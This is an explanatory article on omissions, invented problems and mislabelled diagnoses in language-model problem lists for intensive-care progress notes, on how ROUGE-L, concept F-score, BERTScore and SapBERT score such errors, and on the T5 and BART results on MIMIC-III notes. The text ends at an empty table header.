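# Errors in language-model summaries and problem lists for intensive-care notes, and how they are measured

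## Intensive-care notes, problem lists and the errors a model can make

A problem list is a short list of a hospital patient's active diagnoses and medical problems on a given day. In intensive care, doctors build it from long daily notes that mix prose, tables of measurements and text carried over from earlier days. Researchers have trained language models to write the list, and more recently have prompted larger general-purpose models to write it or to summarise a whole hospital stay. The models leave problems out, add problems the patient does not have, and give real problems the wrong name. Counting these errors is itself a research problem, because doctors word the same diagnosis in several ways and a correct diagnosis may not appear in the note.

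### The progress note

Language models write these summaries and problem lists from progress notes, the daily notes on a hospital patient. Medical students learn to write progress notes in four parts: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan (SOAP). The physician Larry Weed devised this format in the 1960s as part of a medical record organised around the patient's problems.

*Hierarchical Annotation for Building A Suite of Clinical Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2022) sorts the usual headings into four parts. Subjective holds the chief complaint, the recent and past medical history, allergies and family history. Objective holds the physical examination, vital signs, medications, laboratory results and imaging reports. The Assessment describes in a few lines who the patient is and what is wrong today. The Plan lists each problem with its treatment for the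 day. The Assessment and Plan together are by far the longest stretch of the note, and doctors spend most of their reading time there.

*Overview of the Problem List Summarization (ProbSum) 2023 Shared Task* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition in which models received the Subjective, Objective and Assessment parts of a note and had to produce the problem list without seeing the Plan. Its example note is for a 72-year-old man. In the Subjective part, his complaint is diarrhoea, and an endoscopy in the past day found ulcers in the oesophagus, stomach and duodenum. The Objective part opens with a temperature of 38.1 °C and a heart rate of 122. According to the one-sentence Assessment, he has metastatic rectal cancer and superior vena cava (SVC) syndrome, an obstruction of the large vein that drains the upper body. He takes a blood thinner, came in with diarrhoea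 that his doctors attributed to chemotherapy, and is now bleeding from the rectum and vomiting blood. Human annotators drew six problems from the Plan: GI (gastrointestinal) bleed, diarrhoea, diffuse ulceration from the oesophagus through the duodenum, acute renal failure, SVC syndrome and rectal cancer.

The note comes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that it covers 38,597 adult patients who entered critical-care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The team removed names and other identifiers and shifted each patient's dates into the next century, keeping the intervals between events. Researchers get access after taking a course on protecting human research participants and signing an agreement not to identify anyone.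 Different groups can therefore test their models on the same notes, which is rare with hospital data. However, every note reflects the habits of one hospital, in 2012 at the latest. *DENSE* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) also reports that only about 8.56% of hospital visits in MIMIC-III have any progress note.

### Why these notes are hard

The original Assessment of the 72-year-old man is 23 words long and includes the abbreviations "CA" for cancer and "BRBPR" for bright red blood per rectum. A reader needs medical training to expand such abbreviations, and sometimes also needs context, since "PE" can mean physical examination or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).

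The volume of numbers is another difficulty. Johnson and colleagues' database holds a mean of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements for each hospital admission. Many of these end up in the notes, and those annotated by Gao and colleagues had an average of four separate laboratory sections each. A table pasted into a text file loses its columns, and a model has to work out which number belongs to which test and whether the value is abnormal.

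Much of the text in intensive-care notes is copied from elsewhere in the record. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, traced the origin of every character in progress notes from the medical intensive care unit of one US academic hospital between 2017 and 2022. Residents, the doctors in training who write most of the notes there, copied 50% of their text, used templates to fill in 34%, and typed or dictated 16%. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with drug records, orders and reports, and found errors in 86% of the notes. One note recorded that a patient's venous oxygen level had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, but the level had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug. Only one person checked for errors, and the notes were written a decade or more after those in MIMIC-III, so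 the figures do not apply directly to that dataset. However, doctors were copying text before either set of notes was written, and nothing in the text of such a note shows a model which sentences are new and which were copied.

Diagnoses become outdated in the same way. A pneumonia that antibiotics cured on day three may still be in the note on day nine, next to text included only for billing. Other diagnoses never appear in words. *Summarizing Patients' Problems from Hospital Progress Notes Using Pre-trained Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2022) gives leukocytosis (a high white-cell count) and anaemia (too few red cells or too little haemoglobin) as examples. Doctors put them on the list, and the evidence is usually a laboratory value. Acute renal failure in the 72-year-old man is similar, since his Assessment does not mention the kidneys. Some doctors do not name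 problems even in the Plan. Gao and colleagues set aside 741 notes, 49% of those they reviewed for their annotated collection, because the Plan went through organ systems ("Renal", "Cardiovascular") without stating a diagnosis.

### What a problem list is for, and what an error in it can do

For Weed, the problem list was the centre of the record. It quickly tells the next doctor what is wrong with the patient, and it organises the rest of the note. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, add that software also depends on it. For example, a program that warns against a drug in heart failure works only if heart failure is on the list. The list described here is the one that clinicians keep in a patient's electronic record for years, whereas the models write a list for a single day. Both lists are prone to the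 same two kinds of error, which *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* describes as major problems that nobody enters (false negatives) and minor or inactive ones that accumulate (false positives).

A false entry in a patient's record can lead doctors to test for a disease the patient does not have. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His past history and problem list included "PE", which can mean pulmonary embolism, so the physician ordered a CT scan to look for a clot in the lung. The patient said he had never had such a clot. Nearly ten years earlier, "PE" had stood for "physical examination", and someone had probably pasted it under the wrong heading. The patient was not harmed.

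PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, a case commentary from a US government patient-safety site, describes the opposite failure, which had a much worse outcome. After a motorcycle crash, a scan of a 38-year-old man's neck showed a little blood or fluid around the spinal cord, but no progress note mentioned it. For days the notes repeated a copied examination in which he moved all his limbs, while a nurse recorded that he could not move his legs. A second scan on day 13 found a large collection of blood pressing on the cord, and he was left almost completely paralysed below the neck. The omission may not have been the only cause, since the doctors may also have failed to examine him or to hear from the nurse. But a model's summary of those progress notes would also have omitted the finding.

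Cases like these show what can happen but not how often. There is some experimental evidence that a wrong label changes what doctors do. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021), 44 physicians assessed a mannequin with a simulated heart attack. Some heard from the "patient" that the family doctor suspected a pulmonary embolism; the others heard only that it was an emergency. Twenty of the 21 physicians without a prior diagnosis recognised the heart attack, compared with 15 of the 23 given the wrong one. The misled group also ordered more blood tests for clots and gave nitroglycerine, a heart drug, less often. A family doctor's remark is different from an entry in a problem list, and the physicians had only minutes, but an intensive-care doctor who takes over a patient at night and reads the list first is in a somewhat similar position.

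It is less clear whether a more complete list improves care. In the trial by Wright and colleagues, alerts led clinicians to add 4.6 times as many missing problems, but the standard quality measures did not improve. Those measures covered care such as cholesterol tests for clinic patients, so they are weak evidence about care for a patient on a ventilator.

### How a model produces the list

Extractive summarisation copies phrases from a text, while abstractive summarisation writes new ones. A simple extractor for clinical notes returns the phrases that match entries in UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. It cannot infer "leukocytosis" from a raised white-cell count if the note does not contain the term. It can also report a symptom the patient does not have if it ignores negation, for example by extracting "chest pain" from "no chest pain".

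Researchers first produced abstractive lists with sequence-to-sequence models, which read one text and write another. The most relevant here are T5 and BART, both from around 2020, which are small and old by present standards. Their training has two stages.

In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled general text. The training program damages a passage, for instance by replacing a few short stretches with a marker, and the model has to restore the missing words. After enough passages, it has picked up grammar, common facts and which words tend to go together, but few of those passages are intensive-care notes.

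Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the actual task. Each example is a pair: a note, x, and its reference list, y, the list that humans made for it. Software cuts both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the list the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the note and the reference tokens so far. The probability of the whole list is the product of these steps:

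p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase this product over all the pairs, which is equivalent to reducing the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors.

A new note has no reference list, so the model continues from its own output. It computes probabilities for the first token from the note. The software picks a likely token, say "GI", and feeds it back to the model. "Bleed" is now a likely second token, and a separator and the start of another problem may follow. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit.

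Nothing in this loop checks the finished list against the note. If "hypertension" often follows "diabetes" in the training lists, the model can give it a high probability for a diabetic patient whose blood pressure is normal. The model can also produce the end marker too early. Evidence may be missing from the input, too. Gao and colleagues limited the input for T5 and BART to 512 tokens and cut off the rest, and the laboratory and vital-sign tables alone can take up much of that limit.

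Prompting uses a large language model without fine-tuning it, so its parameters don't change. The user gives the model the note and an instruction, such as to list the active problems in order of importance, and perhaps a few worked examples. The model still writes token by token, but it has trained on far more text than T5, including medical text, and current models accept inputs many times longer than 512 tokens, so the whole note fits. However, a prompted model hasn't been trained on the reference lists. A fine-tuned T5 learns from hundreds of pairs that the hospital's lists are terse and say "CAD" for coronary artery disease. A prompted model may write the full name, add an explanation and include twice as many problems. These differences are as much in style as in accuracy, and any score that compares the model's words with a short reference list will combine the two.

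### Omissions, invented problems and wrong names

An omission is a relevant problem or finding that the output leaves out. If the 72-year-old man's list left out acute renal failure, a doctor who relied on it might give him a drug at a dose his kidneys could not clear. An invented problem, often called a hallucination, is one that the record does not support, such as "stroke" if nothing in his record pointed to one. A mislabelled problem is real but has the wrong name, organ, cause, severity or status. "History of GI bleed" would have the wrong status, because he is bleeding now.

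Grattan and colleagues sorted the errors in human-written notes into similar categories. Of the 521 errors they found in copied text, 61% were omissions, 28% contradicted what staff had done or ordered, and 11% were out of date.

How these errors are classified depends on the counting method. A strict comparison with the reference list would count "history of GI bleed" as two errors, omitting the active bleed and inventing a past one. The record itself can also be wrong. If a model summarised the chart in Hirschtick's case and listed a past pulmonary embolism, the entry would be false, but it would not count as invented under the definition above because the chart supports it. The model would have repeated a human error, and a grader who saw only the chart would mark the entry correct.

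Diagnoses that rest on laboratory values are the hardest to classify. If a note gives a haemoglobin well below normal and the model writes "anaemia", it has done what a doctor would do, even though the word isn't in the note. A harder case would arise if a model added "sepsis", a dangerous reaction to infection, to the example. The temperature of 38.1 °C and heart rate of 122 both fit sepsis, but blood loss could also explain the fast pulse, and a mild fever has many causes. Clinicians might disagree about whether the diagnosis is a good inference or an invention, and the note may not contain enough information to decide.

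Wright and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their alerts, which inferred missing diagnoses from drugs, test results and other coded data. In earlier work, the group had counted a high result on a long-term blood-sugar test as evidence of diabetes if the patient was taking metformin, a diabetes drug. Their software suggested the diagnosis to a clinician, who could ask the patient about it and accept or ignore the suggestion. Someone grading a model's list years later has only the record and usually a reference list, which can mislead the grader. If whoever wrote the reference list left out anaemia as too minor to treat, the grader will count a sound inference of anaemia as an invented problem. The model can also be marked down for omitting a diagnosis that the writer knew from the bedside but that the rest of the note does not support.

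## One problem list scored by word overlap and by medical concept

Even when a reference list is correct, a grader has to decide whether the model's list names the same problems in different words. A clinician can do this by reading both lists, but that is slow, so researchers usually also run a program that scores how closely the two texts match. The usual choice is ROUGE-L, which counts shared words. The organisers of ProbSum ranked the entries by it, although Gao and colleagues wrote in their overview of the task that it "does not assess semantics". Other scores first turn the words into medical codes or into vectors (lists of numbers). The six problems of the 72-year-old man with the GI bleed show how each score works.

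### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If L is the number of words in that series, then:

precision = L / (words in the output)

recall = L / (words in the reference list)

F1 = 2L / (words in the output + words in the reference list)

Precision falls when the model writes words that are not in the reference list, and recall falls when it leaves reference words out. Studies usually report F1, which combines the two.

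Software finds L by comparing longer and longer openings of the two texts. L(i, j) is the value for the first i words of the output and the first j words of the reference. If word i of the output is the same as word j of the reference, L(i, j) is L(i−1, j−1) + 1. Otherwise, it is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

The man's reference list has 18 words. The calculations here ignore capitals and semicolons and use no stemming (cutting words back to a common root). Gao and colleagues also removed the semicolons before scoring in their experiments with T5 and BART, so the scored text didn't mark where one problem ended and the next began. The table shows how the scores change if a model copies the reference list perfectly but leaves out one problem.

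| Problem left out | Words | ROUGE-L F1 of the remaining list |
|---|---|---|
| GI Bleed | 2 | 0.94 |
| diarrhea | 1 | 0.97 |
| diffuse ulceration from the esophagus through the duodenum | 8 | 0.71 |
| Acute Renal Failure | 3 | 0.91 |
| SVC Syndrome | 2 | 0.94 |
| Rectal CA | 2 | 0.94 |

Omitting a problem lowers the score more when the doctor used more words to describe it. Leaving out the bleed, the most urgent problem on the list, lowers the score by 0.06. Leaving out the ulcers lowers it by 0.29, mainly because the doctor described where they were.

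The next table scores four outputs, all made up for the arithmetic.

| Output | Words | L | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list: "GI bleed; diarrhea; acute renal failure; SVC syndrome; rectal CA" | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Wrong organ: the short list with "respiratory" in place of "renal" | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Reversed: all six reference problems, last one first | 18 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
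| Synonyms: "gastrointestinal hemorrhage; loose stools; esophageal and duodenal ulcers; AKI; superior vena cava obstruction; metastatic rectal cancer" | 16 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Changing "renal" to "respiratory" lowers the ROUGE-L score by 0.07. To a doctor, this is a serious error, because the list now includes lung failure, which nothing in the man's example note supports, and no longer mentions his kidneys. The synonym list covers all six problems, and its extra word, "metastatic", is correct because it comes from his Assessment. But it loses nearly all of its score because "rectal" is the only word it shares with the reference. A researcher choosing between these two outputs by ROUGE-L would pick the one with the wrong organ, which scores ten times as high.

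The reversed list contains every word of the reference and still scores 0.44. A common subsequence must keep words in the same order in both texts, so it can include words from only one of the six problems, and the longest problem is the eight-word description of the ulcers. The order can be informative, because doctors often put the most urgent problem first. However, a list in an unhelpful order is still correct, and here it scores well below the one with the wrong organ.

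Stemming helps only a little. The usual English stemmer reduces both "ulcers" and "ulceration" to "ulcer", which would raise L for the synonym list from 1 to 2 and F1 to 0.12. But stemming can't match "AKI" (acute kidney injury) with "acute renal failure".

Output length also affects the score. If a prompted model copied the reference list exactly and added 18 words of explanation, L would be 18 and the output would be 36 words long, giving an F1 of 0.67. The short list scores higher, even though it omits the ulcers.

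### Concept F-score

The concept F-score compares medical codes instead of words. The codes come from UMLS, which collects names from many medical vocabularies. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Unique Identifiers in the Metathesaurus*, a UMLS concept is a meaning that can have many names. Each concept has a code made of the letter C and seven digits. For example, NCBI's *Gastrointestinal hemorrhage*, an entry in a US government database, lists the code C0017181 and the synonyms "GI bleeding" and "gastrointestinal bleed".

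The calculation has three steps. A program called a concept extractor searches both lists for names that occur in UMLS. It replaces each name with its code, which leaves one set of codes for the output and one for the reference. The score is then an ordinary F1 on the two sets:

F1 = 2 × (codes in both sets) / (codes in the output + codes in the reference)

A perfect extractor would find exactly one code for each problem and treat "rectal CA" and "metastatic rectal cancer" as the same disease. With it, the synonym list and the reversed list would both score 1.00. The short list has five of the six codes and would score 10/11, or 0.91. The list with the wrong organ has four correct codes out of five and would score 8/11, or 0.73. The ranking is now sensible, and the wrong organ lowers the score by 0.18, more than twice as much as under ROUGE-L. Each problem also counts once, however many words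 the doctor used for it.

Real extractors are less reliable. Gao and colleagues used QuickUMLS, a program that looks for approximate matches between strings of characters, as Georgetown University's *QuickUMLS* describes. The user sets how close a match must be. A strict setting misses misspellings and unusual abbreviations, while a loose one returns codes for terms that merely look similar. Gao and colleagues reported that the tuning was "tricky" and that the program could extract too many concepts or too few.

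A doctor would count the man's "diffuse ulceration from the esophagus through the duodenum" as one problem, but a medical vocabulary is unlikely to have a single entry for it. An extractor might instead return separate codes for ulceration, oesophagus and duodenum. The reference would then have eight codes instead of six, and the short list's score would drop from 0.91 to 0.77 even though its content had not changed. "CA" could also be miscoded, because a program that ignores capitals may match it to calcium.

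UMLS does not always give synonyms a single code. Some of the pairs in the example do share one. CISMeF's *Diarrhea*, an entry in a catalogue run by Rouen University Hospital, includes "loose stools" among the UMLS synonyms. For kidney failure, however, the entries differ. BioPortal's *Acute kidney injury*, which reproduces an entry from the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, puts AKI and acute renal failure together under C0022660. CISMeF's *acute kidney injury*, based on the subject headings that medical librarians use, has the code C2609414 and lists acute renal failure as a narrower term, since an injured kidney has not necessarily failed.

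The terms for the blocked vein pose the same difficulty. CISMeF's *superior vena cava syndrome* gives "SVC syndrome" and "superior vena cava obstruction" the same code, C0038833, but NCBI's *Obstruction of the superior vena cava* lists the obstruction under C1336532.

Suppose the extractor gave "AKI" and "superior vena cava obstruction" the codes C2609414 and C1336532, and gave the reference's wording the other two. The synonym list would then match four of six codes and score 0.67, below the 0.73 of the list with the wrong organ. If the ulcers also failed to match, it would score 0.50. The concept F-score gives no partial credit for related codes, so acute kidney injury would count as no closer to acute renal failure than a stroke would.

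### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore, which gives partial credit, for texts that say the same thing in different words. In one of their examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, wrongly ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the former repeats the reference's opening words.

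BERTScore begins by cutting both texts into tokens. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it, so "failure" gets a slightly different vector after "renal" than after "heart". The program then calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the output and every token in the reference. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Each token keeps only its best match in the other text:

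recall = the average, over the reference tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any output token

precision = the average, over the output tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any reference token

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Reversing the list lowers the score only slightly, because a word's best match can be anywhere in the other text. The small loss comes from each word having different neighbours. The synonym list should also score much higher than under ROUGE-L, provided that BERT places "hemorrhage" near "bleed" and "cancer" near "CA". A model trained on general text learns the first pair more easily than the second.

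BERTScore can do worse than word overlap at penalizing a wrong organ. If each word in the list with the wrong organ is one token, the nine correct words match perfectly, and "respiratory" has a similarity of 0.80 to its nearest reference word, "renal", then precision is 9.8/10, or 0.98. The 0.80 is made up, but a high similarity is plausible because both words are adjectives for an organ system and often come before "failure". ROUGE-L gave the same list a precision of 0.90.

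Omissions lower the score only a little, for a similar reason. If a model leaves out acute renal failure, each of the tokens "acute", "renal" and "failure" is still matched to the most similar token elsewhere in the output, and several reference tokens can share one match. An omitted problem therefore scores zero only if nothing in the output resembles it.

Raw BERTScores also tend to fall in a narrow range, because even unrelated tokens usually have some similarity. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences, took the average score b of those unrelated pairs, and rescaled each result to (score − b)/(1 − b). With a b of 0.80, for instance, 0.98 becomes 0.90. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing which output ranks higher. It also means that a BERTScore of 0.5 in one study may not be comparable with 0.5 in another, and neither is comparable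 with a ROUGE-L of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 363 systems for machine translation and image captioning, and it agreed with human judgements better than existing scores did. This is limited evidence about how well it scores terse lists of diagnoses, because most of those texts were full sentences and a wrong word in a caption is rarely dangerous.

### SapBERT score

Medical synonyms often share no words. Gao and colleagues give the example of "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI", which all name the same diagnosis. To handle such synonyms, they calculated BERTScore with vectors from SapBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on UMLS. This combination is called the SapBERT score.

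Liu, Shareghi and colleagues (2020) describe the extra training in *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations*. They used about 9.7 million English names with UMLS codes to build 11.8 million pairs of names that share a code. The model turns each name into one vector. In each batch, the training program selects the hard cases, where a name's vector is closer to that of a name with a different code than to that of a true synonym. For hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and lupus, variant spellings are easy to match, but the brand name "Plaquenil" and the abbreviation "HCQ" are hard. Without this selection, accuracy on a set of health terms from social media fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

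For each name i, the program reduces this quantity:

(1/α) log(1 + Σₙ exp(α(Sᵢₙ − ε))) + (1/β) log(1 + Σₚ exp(−β(Sᵢₚ − ε)))

S is the cosine similarity of two names, n runs over the hard names with a different code, and p runs over the hard synonyms. The left-hand term is large when the similarity to a name with a different code is above the threshold ε, so reducing this term pushes the two names apart. The right-hand term is large when the similarity to a synonym is below ε, so reducing it pulls the synonyms together. The constants α and β control how much the worst pairs dominate.

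Liu and colleagues tested the model after its extra training by looking up the nearest UMLS name for terms in published datasets. On one set of disease names, the nearest name was correct 92.0% of the time, up from 77.8% before the extra training. On MedMentions, which covers many kinds of medical concept, accuracy rose only from 43.9% to 50.8%.

The SapBERT score should raise the synonym list further than BERTScore does, since training has brought the vectors for "gastrointestinal hemorrhage" and "GI bleed" closer together. It also needs no extractor, so it doesn't fail completely when UMLS has two codes for a blocked vein. Training also pushes apart the names of renal and respiratory failure, which have different codes. But SapBERT was trained to align one vector for a whole name, whereas the score compares the vectors of single tokens. "AKI" and "acute renal failure" may be close as whole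 names, but the score still matches "acute", "renal" and "failure" separately. In the list with the wrong organ, "acute" and "failure" still match well.

Gao and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which uses SapBERT to turn each list into a single vector and scores the pair by cosine similarity. SapBERT was trained on short names, not lists of six problems, and one number for the whole list cannot show which problem is wrong. *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) later compared ten automatic scores with clinicians' grades. The token-by-token SapBERT score correlated best with the grades, but the correlation was weak.

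### Negation, status and importance

Small words can reverse the meaning of a diagnosis, but all of these scores give them little weight. If the short list began with "no GI bleed", ROUGE-L would fall from 0.71 to 0.69, because the output would be one word longer. With "history of GI bleed", it would fall to 0.67. The concept F-score might not change, because a simple extractor finds "GI bleed" in both phrases, unless it recognises the longer phrase as a separate concept. A step that detects negation would help with "no", but it is harder to detect whether a problem is current or past, since a note can make clear that a problem is over without using the word "history".

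BERT's vectors depend on context, so the vector for "bleed" after "no" differs somewhat from the vector for "bleed" alone. This difference has little effect on the score, which averages the similarity of every token in the list. SapBERT is probably no better at telling the two apart, because Liu and colleagues trained it on names alone, without the sentences in which doctors use them.

None of the scores measures clinical importance. With a perfect extractor, omitting the bleed lowers the concept F-score from 1.00 to 0.91, and so does omitting the diarrhoea. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting for BERTScore, but it is based on rarity. A token's weight is −log f, where f is the share of reference texts that contain it, so a token in half of the lists has a weight of 0.69 and a token in one list out of a hundred has a weight of 4.6. In intensive care, some of the most dangerous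 problems are also the most common. Sepsis and respiratory failure are among the ten most frequent diagnoses in ProbSum's test set, so with this weighting a model would lose less of its score for missing either of them than for missing a rare condition that needs no treatment.

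## T5 and BART trained on 768 intensive-care notes

In 2022, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and BART to write problem lists and graded the output with ROUGE-L, the concept F-score and two scores based on SapBERT. Later studies reused the notes and reference lists, along with their flaws. The experiment also gives a first look at how much the scores disagree on real output.

In the main experiments, the models received only a small part of each note, either the Assessment (43 tokens on average) or the Assessment with the Subjective part (71 tokens on average). From this they had to produce the problems that the doctor named in the Plan.

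### How two medical students made the reference lists

Two medical students, supervised by two intensive-care physicians, annotated 768 progress notes sampled from MIMIC-III. A Plan in these notes has 7.7 subsections on average, usually one per problem. The students gave each subsection one of four labels for its relation to the Assessment, then marked the words that named the problem.

The label "Direct" marked the primary diagnosis, and "Indirect" marked past problems and consequences of the primary diagnosis. "Not Relevant" covered subsections without a diagnosis, such as those on nutrition. *Progress Note Understanding* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an indirect problem in a 60-year-old man who came to hospital with food stuck in his throat or gullet. His Plan mentions a shadow on the chest X-ray and suspected aspiration pneumonitis, a lung inflammation from inhaling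 food or fluid.

The remaining label was "Neither". *Track 3*, n2c2's page about a public competition that used the same labels, defines it as a problem in the Plan that the day's note does not mention. The reference lists combine the 1,404 direct problems and the 1,599 indirect ones, about four per note. Gao, Caskey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tasks 1 and 3 from Progress Note Understanding Suite of Tasks* that they left out the "Neither" problems because a model could not discover them from the rest of the note.

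This rule is reasonable for grading a summary, but it removed 39% of the subsections that named a problem or symptom. The students labeled these 1,913 subsections "Neither", which they used more than any other label. The reference list is therefore often much shorter than the doctor's own list, and a model loses precision if it correctly infers one of the missing problems.

The guidelines that Gao and colleagues published also made an exception to the rule for problems closely related to the primary diagnosis, for instance because they affected the same organ system. These counted as indirect even if the note had not mentioned them, so some reference lists may contain problems that the input contains no evidence of. The students disagreed most often about whether a problem was "Indirect" or "Neither", which happened for 9.83% of all the labels compared. In the competition, eight teams trained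 models to predict the label from the Assessment and a Plan subsection. Their best systems also had trouble with indirect problems, averaging an F1 of 0.67 on "Indirect", against 0.80 on "Neither" and 0.81 on "Direct".

The students' overall agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the students agreed, 81.9%, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, which must have been about 30% to give a kappa of 0.74. This kappa is respectable for a task that needs medical judgement, but it comes from only 10 notes, or about 77 labels at the average number per note, so changing one label would move the agreement by more than a percentage point. The later overview of the competition reports a kappa of 0.76. More reassuringly, each student had to reach a kappa above 0.80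 with a supervising physician before working alone, and the physician audited the work after about 200 notes.

Kappa also measured agreement on the four labels only. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the students marked the same words as the name of the problem, and ROUGE-L depends on those words. The guidelines told the students to leave out descriptive detail. In one example, "SVT with hypotension: This occurred in setting of having RA/RV manipulated with ...", the students were supposed to mark only the first three words. (SVT is a fast heart rhythm, and the wire had touched the right side of the heart.) But the paper on T5 and BART prints a reference list that includes the whole quoted text.

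That list is for a 53-year-old woman with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). It names six problems in 22 words, 10 of which describe the wire. A model that gave all six problems in the doctor's words and order, but left out those 10 words, would get a ROUGE-L F1 of 24/34, or 0.71.

The paper describes 768 notes but reports using 700 for fine-tuning and 92 for testing, a total of 792. The team's released dataset excludes three duplicates, which leaves 765 notes, 87 of them in the test set. Scores on the released test set are therefore not strictly comparable with those from 2022.

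### The baseline and two kinds of extra training

The team's baseline was QuickUMLS, a program that extracts medical concepts but cannot choose between them. They ran it on the Assessment and treated every concept it found as the output.

Seven hundred examples are few for fine-tuning, so the team made more by swapping in synonyms. QuickUMLS found the medical terms in an Assessment or a reference list, a second program looked up other names with the same UMLS code, and a third replaced the terms at random. For example, "ARF" might become "acute renal failure". An Assessment with five terms and four names for each has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible versions. The team capped the number of versions at 1,000 and ended up with about 132,000 extra pairs.

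To check the quality of these pairs, the team compared 2,000 of them with their originals. The altered reference lists shared 14% of their tokens with the originals, but their average SapBERT similarity was 83 out of 100. The altered Assessments shared 38% of their tokens and had an average similarity of 89. This check is partly circular because the synonyms and SapBERT's extra training both came from UMLS. It could therefore have missed terms that the extractor had miscoded.

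The other addition was more pre-training, for T5 only. The team trained T5 to restore hidden words in the Assessment and Plan sections of 293,000 MIMIC-III progress notes, 181,000 of them by nurses. They tried hiding random stretches of text and, separately, concept masking, which hid terms that QuickUMLS had found in UMLS, up to 15% of the tokens.

The woman with cirrhosis was "transferred to the liver service for acute renal failure". If the program hides "to the", T5 can restore the words from grammar alone, but to restore "acute renal failure" it has to use the rest of the text, such as a rising creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) or a change in treatment. The team hoped T5 would learn how findings, treatments and diagnoses go together. They then fine-tuned it on the annotated notes as before.

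The team excluded the test notes from the extra pre-training but, as the paper describes it, did not exclude notes from other days of the same hospital stay. Doctors copy much of a note from one day to the next, so T5 may have trained on near copies of some test notes, including the Plans that contained the answers. The paper reports no test of whether this raised the scores.

### The best T5 gained on wording more than on content

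Gao and colleagues report all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives their results for direct and indirect problems combined. The input is the Assessment alone unless the row lists the Subjective part, and "synonyms" means the training included the extra pairs.

| System | ROUGE-L | SapBERT score | Whole-list similarity | Concept F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline extractor | 13.45 | 50.32 | 68.61 | 43.93 |
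| BART | 11.56 | 48.48 | 66.86 | 38.36 |
| T5 | 14.82 | 49.89 | 67.49 | 44.51 |
| T5, synonyms | 15.00 | 50.36 | 67.32 | 44.55 |
| T5, Subjective part added, synonyms | 10.93 | 50.42 | 67.19 | 24.83 |
| T5, random masking, synonyms | 12.12 | 50.20 | 63.08 | 45.58 |
| T5, concept masking | 18.72 | 54.03 | 64.69 | 42.69 |
| T5, concept masking, synonyms | 18.80 | 55.29 | 66.08 | 44.56 |

Concept masking with synonyms was clearly the best system by ROUGE-L, scoring 5.35 points (40%) above the baseline. But its concept F-score was only 0.63 above the baseline and 0.05 above plain T5. If the F-score is roughly right, the extra training hardly changed how well T5 named the patients' problems.

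The most likely explanation is that T5 learned to word its lists as the hospital's doctors did. The reference lists consist of phrases from Plan sections, and the extra pre-training used hundreds of thousands of those sections. A model that has learned to write "htn" where the doctors write "HTN" (hypertension) matches one more word in the reference list, whether or not it has become better at diagnosis. The SapBERT score also rose by about five points, which only partly fits this explanation, although identical wording raises that score too.

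The rankings of other systems also depend on the score, and any of three systems could be called the best. T5 with random masking had the highest concept F-score, but its ROUGE-L was below the baseline's. T5 with the Subjective part and synonyms had the lowest concept F-score in the study, but its SapBERT score was slightly above the baseline's. The baseline had the highest whole-list similarity.

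During fine-tuning, the team tested each model at intervals on a separate set of notes and kept the version with the highest ROUGE-L. The synonym pairs could lower that score because they taught the model to use names that the doctor might not have chosen. This may be why the pairs added only 0.18 points for plain T5 and 0.09 for BART.

Adding the Subjective section lowered plain T5's score from 14.82 to 10.89 and BART's from 11.56 to 9.25. Gao and colleagues suggest that most Subjective sections in intensive-care notes are empty. Empty sections would explain a lack of improvement but not T5's drop of nearly four points.

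With 92 test notes and no confidence intervals, small differences in the table may be due to chance, including the 0.63-point gain in the concept F-score and the gap in ROUGE-L between plain T5 and the baseline. The 5.35-point gain is less likely to be chance, but the score that improved is a weak measure of whether the diagnoses are right.

### Explicit, direct and indirect problems

The team also scored three subsets of the problems. Explicit problems are those QuickUMLS found in both the Assessment and the reference list. An explicit problem can also be direct or indirect. For the woman with cirrhosis, acute renal failure is both explicit and direct.

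| System | Score | Explicit | Direct | Indirect |
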